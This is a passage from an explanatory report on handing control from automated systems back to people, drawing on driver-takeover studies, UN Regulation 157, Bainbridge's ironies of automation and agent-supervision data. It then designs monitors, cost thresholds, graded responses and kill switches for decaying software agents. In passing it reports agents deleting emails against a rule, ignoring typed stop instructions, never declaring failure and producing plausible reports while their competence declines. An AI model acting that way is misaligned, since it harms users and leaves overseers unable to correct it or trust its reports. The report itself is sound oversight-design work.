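The figures for traffic, anticipation and type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time probably took longer to respond because they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time instead of trying to make them respond faster. Some of the fastest responses were hazardous, with severe braking or steering.

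The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning people need. Suppose individual takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 41% of drivers would respond too late if they had 3 seconds' warning, compared with about 1% if they had 8 seconds. Real tails can be longer, since *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites non-critical takeovers that took up to 25.7 seconds. Published averages can also leave out drivers who never responded.

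Some cars give far less warning than this. In three scenarios from *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one real car requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. Both lead times are shorter than the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

Drivers who touch the controls do not always avert the danger. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes drivers who pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who recommend that the car stop automatically, without asking the driver, when the driver has almost no chance of regaining stable control.

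### Takeover after a long automated drive

People may get worse at taking over the longer a machine runs without them, so the human fallback can decay along with the agent. *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois et al., 2019) tested 30 people in a driving simulator. Each watched a film while the car drove itself for 10 minutes, then an hour, then another 10 minutes, and was asked to take over at the end of each period. After the hour, drivers were drowsier, reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply.

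The fixed order matters because people usually improve with practice. By the hour-long period, drivers had already done one takeover, which should have made them faster than in the first period. Their slower reactions are therefore fairly good evidence that duration had an effect. The improvement in the last period is weaker evidence, because practice could explain some of it.

In *Getting back in the loop*, Portron, Perrotte and colleagues (2024) assigned 51 students to 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of automated driving, after which they had 8.3 seconds to avoid an obstacle. Performance did not get steadily worse with duration, and the 15-minute group was the safest overall. But with 12 or 13 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate trend. The clearest result was that drivers did much better when they repeated the same drive after a break.

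*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) compared manual driving on a test track with takeovers after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation. A person in the back seat, whom the participants knew only as a safety driver, simulated the automation. All 17 participants took over well before a narrow lane of traffic cones, and nobody crashed. They drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder after automation, but the effects were smaller than in earlier simulator studies. The test was also easier than in those studies, with speeds of about 70 kilometres per hour, a practice run through the cones and 9 to 11 seconds between the takeover request and the first cone. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell whether the real car or the generous timing explained the smaller effects.

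These experiments support practice and early warning more firmly than any particular limit on running time. A scheduled handback may also help. In *Exploring the timing of disengagement from nondriving related tasks*, drivers who stopped their other task before a scheduled takeover request handled the takeover as well as drivers who had no other task. Those who stopped only after the request were slower, and those who never fully stopped were slower and less safe. The drivers chose when to stop, so those who stopped early may have done better because they were more careful.

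### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a timed procedure for handing control back to the driver in cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. It covers speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour, and its term for the request to the driver is "transition demand".

1. The system issues the demand as soon as it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation, or an unplanned event such as missing lane markings.
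2. It keeps driving while it waits for the driver, and must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure it may start at once.
4. The manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
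5. The system then switches itself off, and the driver cannot use it again until the next time the engine starts.

For planned events, such as a motorway exit, the demand to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if nobody responds. At a steady 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit, so the demand must start at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, ahead. Because the car can stop safely without the driver, this figure doesn't depend on how fast the average driver reacts.

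The car must also check that the driver is available before it needs help. It treats the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and, within 15 seconds, issues a transition demand. Similarly, an operator of a software agent could confirm that somebody is on call before the agent starts a risky stage of its work.

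The regulation requires that a sensor's detection range allow for deterioration over the car's lifetime, and that the system check this range continuously. But the procedure starts only when this self-check detects the problem, so a slow drift that it misses triggers no demand.

Some vehicles will have no driver to take back control. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted global rules for fully automated driving, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that related amendments allow for vehicles without traditional driver controls. The rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring the vehicles' performance once they are on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157.

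### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

In driving experiments, an alarm usually tells people when to act. Noticing a decline without one is harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites Mackworth's experiments as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asks who will notice when the alarm stops working.

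People who are required to keep a log can still write down numbers without noticing what the numbers mean. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* copied positions every hour from a screen without noticing that it also showed the receiver's failure.

Bainbridge argues that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people usually have to take over when something is wrong and the work is harder than normal. They also lack an up-to-date understanding of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called by an alarm to take over from a failing agent can't prepare this way unless the agent can wait.

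Automatic control can also hide the start of a failure by compensating for it until the controller reaches its limits. Bainbridge therefore thinks automatic systems should fail obviously, and that gradual degradation is a problem for whoever has to monitor them, though it is often considered a virtue. A language-model agent that keeps producing plausible reports as its competence declines creates the same problem.

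The paper makes an argument about industrial plants and aircraft, and supports it with other people's studies rather than its own test. Later work has supported the general concern. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. The experiment by Portron and colleagues did not test vigilance, because the drivers were watching a film and waiting for an alarm. Its finding that an hour of automation was not clearly worse than 5 minutes therefore does not contradict a half-hour limit.

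*The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a different objection, that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability, although training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to the situation. Wu's assistant gives some support for this, since a person reading the output found most of the faults that thousands of automated checks had missed. A handback screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" would waste that ability.

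### How often users interrupt and agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, a software agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, so the data provide little evidence about runs of several days.

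| User's experience | Sessions with every action approved automatically | Turns that the user interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New | about 20% | about 5% |
| Experienced | over 40% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy with experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting Claude work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That fits the data, but the experienced group may also differ because people who found the tool unhelpful stopped using it.

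A monitor that treats interruptions as a sign of decay can raise a false alarm when users interrupt more as they gain experience. If a user went from interrupting 5% of turns to 9%, a CUSUM tuned to that rise would raise an alarm after about 670 turns, even if the agent had not changed. The operator would have to compare users with similar experience. The reasons for interrupting also matter. In about a third of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

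Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a request (13%), ask for a password or other access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). Claude itself assigned these categories, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

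All of these reasons concern the task rather than a decline in the agent's reliability, so a high rate of questions does not show that an agent would report its own decay. In Kumar and colleagues' desktop experiment, the agent could declare failure but never did. An agent can also stop asking questions during a run, as often happened after compaction in the inbox experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

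A separate monitor can determine when an agent should defer to a human. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* withheld answers after malformed tool calls, but that signal stopped being useful once the harness made such calls rare. To test whether agents still ask for clarification late in a long run, researchers could give the same ambiguous request to a fresh agent and to a copy of a long-running one, and compare how often each asks.

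### A cost threshold for handing back

An operator doesn't need to be sure that an agent has decayed before handing its work to a person. Let *p* be the probability that it has decayed, *c* the cost of a needless handback, and *H* the extra harm from letting a decayed agent continue until the next check. Handing back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because the cost is wasted only if the agent is healthy. Continuing has an expected cost of *pH*. Handing back is cheaper when

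*p* > *c*/(*c* + *H*)

If a needless handback costs $50 and a decayed agent would do $2,000 of harm, an operator should interrupt the agent once the probability that it has decayed exceeds 50/2,050, or about 2.4%, even if the agent is probably fine.

The threshold depends on how often somebody checks the agent. If a decayed agent does $100 of harm an hour and the next check is 20 hours away, *H* is $2,000. If the next check is 2 hours away, *H* is $200 and the threshold rises to 20%. With frequent checks, the operator can therefore leave the agent running on weaker evidence that it is still competent.

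To use the rule, the operator needs to know the probability that a run has decayed, given whether the monitor raised an alarm. In the earlier example, where 2% of 10,000 monitored runs decayed, that probability was 27% after an alarm. This is far above the 2.4% threshold, so the operator should hand the task back to a human even though most alarms are false. Without an alarm, the probability is about 0.2%, so the agent can continue.

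| Policy for 10,000 runs | Needless handbacks | Decayed runs left alone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand back | 0 | 200 | $400,000 |
| Always hand back | 9,800 | 0 | $490,000 |
| Hand back after an alarm | 490 | 20 | $64,500 |

If only one run in 1,000 decayed, the probability of decay after the same alarm would be about 1.8%, below the threshold. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would raise it to about 24% if it also indicated decay. Rechecking is therefore most useful when decay is rare or handbacks are burdensome.

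Someone has to estimate all these numbers. The least certain is usually *p*, because few operators know how often their agents decay. The rule also treats harm as an average amount of money, which makes it a poor guide to rare catastrophes. An operator may prefer to forbid actions that could cause one, or to require approval every time.

### Lead time and false alarms

The threshold assumes that the person can prevent all the harm. If a handback prevents only a share *r* of it, *H* becomes *rH*. With *r* at one half, the threshold in the first example rises from 2.4% to 4.8%. If the harm will happen before the person can act, *r* is zero, so the lead time has to exceed the takeover time of a slow responder.

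For a software agent, takeover time includes the time a person needs to see the alarm, open the right system and work out what the agent has done. If this takes 20 minutes and the agent is deleting 10 records a minute, it will delete 200 more records before the person is ready. If the alarm comes at night and nobody is on call, takeover time may be eight hours.

Pausing the agent before handing over removes most of the time pressure on the human, and many software jobs can wait, unlike a moving car. The pause has to leave the work in a safe state, as a Simplex fallback does, because a half-finished database transfer may get worse while it waits. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds.

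People who see many false alarms may start dismissing true ones, which can cost more than the time spent on the false ones. Suppose that reviewers in the 10,000-run example dismissed 30% of the true alarms for this reason. They would let 54 more decayed runs continue, at a cost of $108,000, compared with $24,500 for the 490 needless handbacks. The 30% is invented, and an operator would have to measure the real figure by sending reviewers some cases known to be faulty.

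Bainbridge warns that too many flashing red lights will confuse operators, and that making the computer fail more often to keep them alert would destroy their trust in it. Reviewers should therefore know that those test cases are sent from time to time as a drill, and the cases should not look like real failures of the agent.

### Graded responses

Besides letting the agent continue, an operator can recheck the evidence, restore missing rules, restart the agent from a saved state, reduce its permissions, pause it, or hand the work to a person. These options are listed roughly from least to most disruptive to the work.

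Reducing an agent's permissions can cost less than either letting it continue or handing its work back to a human. Suppose that requiring approval for irreversible actions costs $5 in staff time and cuts the harm a decayed agent can do from $2,000 to $300. If the probability of decay is 5%, the expected cost is $100 for continuing, $47.50 for handing back, and $20 for reducing permissions. With these figures, reducing permissions is cheapest whenever the probability of decay is between about 0.3% and 13%.

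Approvals may not take much time if the operator requires them only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need about eight approvals a day. The share will be higher for an agent whose job is to send email.

The right response also depends on the cause, since a restart won't repair a worn sensor.

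| Signal | First response | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| A single alarm from a log monitor | Recheck with a known-answer test or an outside record | Calculation, because most single alarms are false |
| A rule missing from a summary | Restore the rule word for word | Experiments by Chen and by Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
| New errors that follow old ones in the context | Restart from a verified state | Experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Zhao, on artificial tasks |
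| Memory use rising towards a known limit | Restart the program | Ageing models and server tests |
| The agent's record disagrees with an outside one | Pause work that relies on the record, then correct it | Judgement, supported by the *Royal Majesty* accident |
| More interruptions or unread edits over several weeks | Reduce permissions and investigate | Judgement |
| Known-answer tests still fail after a restart | Hand back | Judgement |

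Even responses with experimental support can fail. In the inbox experiment, restoring the rule did not always stop the agent from deleting emails, so the operator should recheck the agent's behaviour afterwards. A restart helps only if the saved state is sound. Nobody has tested the whole sequence of responses on agents with a known, gradual decline.

The operator should depart from the usual order of responses when the agent is about to do something irreversible while an alarm is unresolved. The agent should pause first, and the recheck should happen while it waits. Regulation 157 makes a similar exception, allowing a car to begin its stopping manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

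Automatic repairs can also hide a decline, which is Bainbridge's camouflage problem again. An agent that restarts itself every night, then every six hours, then every hour may keep finishing its jobs while its condition gets worse. The harness should therefore record every repair, and the operator should set a daily repair limit, beyond which the work goes to a person. The limit is a judgement until the operator has enough records to know what is normal.

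### What the person needs to receive

A message that reads only "agent may be unreliable" leaves the person to reconstruct hours of work. For the agent that lost the rule about deleting records while moving invoices to a new database, a useful handback might contain the following.

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 14 of 20 tables copied, and the 15th half copied | Both databases |
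| Irreversible actions | 212 old records deleted without a backup, and three emails sent to customers | Database and mail-server logs |
| Reason for the alarm | The 13:50 summary omits the rule to ask before deleting | The monitor |
| Work to recheck | Everything after 13:50 | The harness log |
| Time available | The billing program will read the new database at 18:00 | The job schedule |
| Stop | A control that cuts off the agent's access to the databases and email | A console that the agent cannot change |

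None of these entries comes from the agent's own summary, because the fault that caused the alarm may have corrupted it. The summary can still help explain what the agent was trying to do, if the screen labels it as unverified. Bainbridge cites a similar suggestion for industrial plants, in which the main readings reach the operator through direct wiring and software displays provide the detail.

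The list of irreversible actions should come near the top of the handoff because the person may need to respond urgently outside the system, for example by calling a customer. The reason for the alarm helps the person decide how much of the earlier work to trust. If the monitor detects a gradual decline, the fault probably began well before the alarm, so the person should recheck all work done since the agent last passed an independent test.

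This choice of what to put in a handback note rests mostly on judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that warnings that also showed where the hazard was did not make drivers take over faster, though they note that such warnings might still improve what drivers do after taking over. A test for software agents would give reviewers the same failing job with different handback notes, and measure both how quickly they started and how many faults they found.

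The stop must work even when typed instructions have no effect, as happened to Summer Yue. Cutting off the agent's access or ending its process from another program doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The stop also has to reach any sub-agents and scheduled jobs the agent has started. The operator should test it during a normal run, including from a phone.

Regulation 157 requires the off control to be protected against accidental use and visible whenever the system is active. A demand for the driver to take over lasts until the driver switches the system off or the stopping manoeuvre begins, even if the car has already sounded a warning. A software handback should likewise stay open until a named person confirms that they have the work, with a call to a second person if the first doesn't answer. The agent should stay paused in the meantime and resume only when somebody restarts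 it on purpose.
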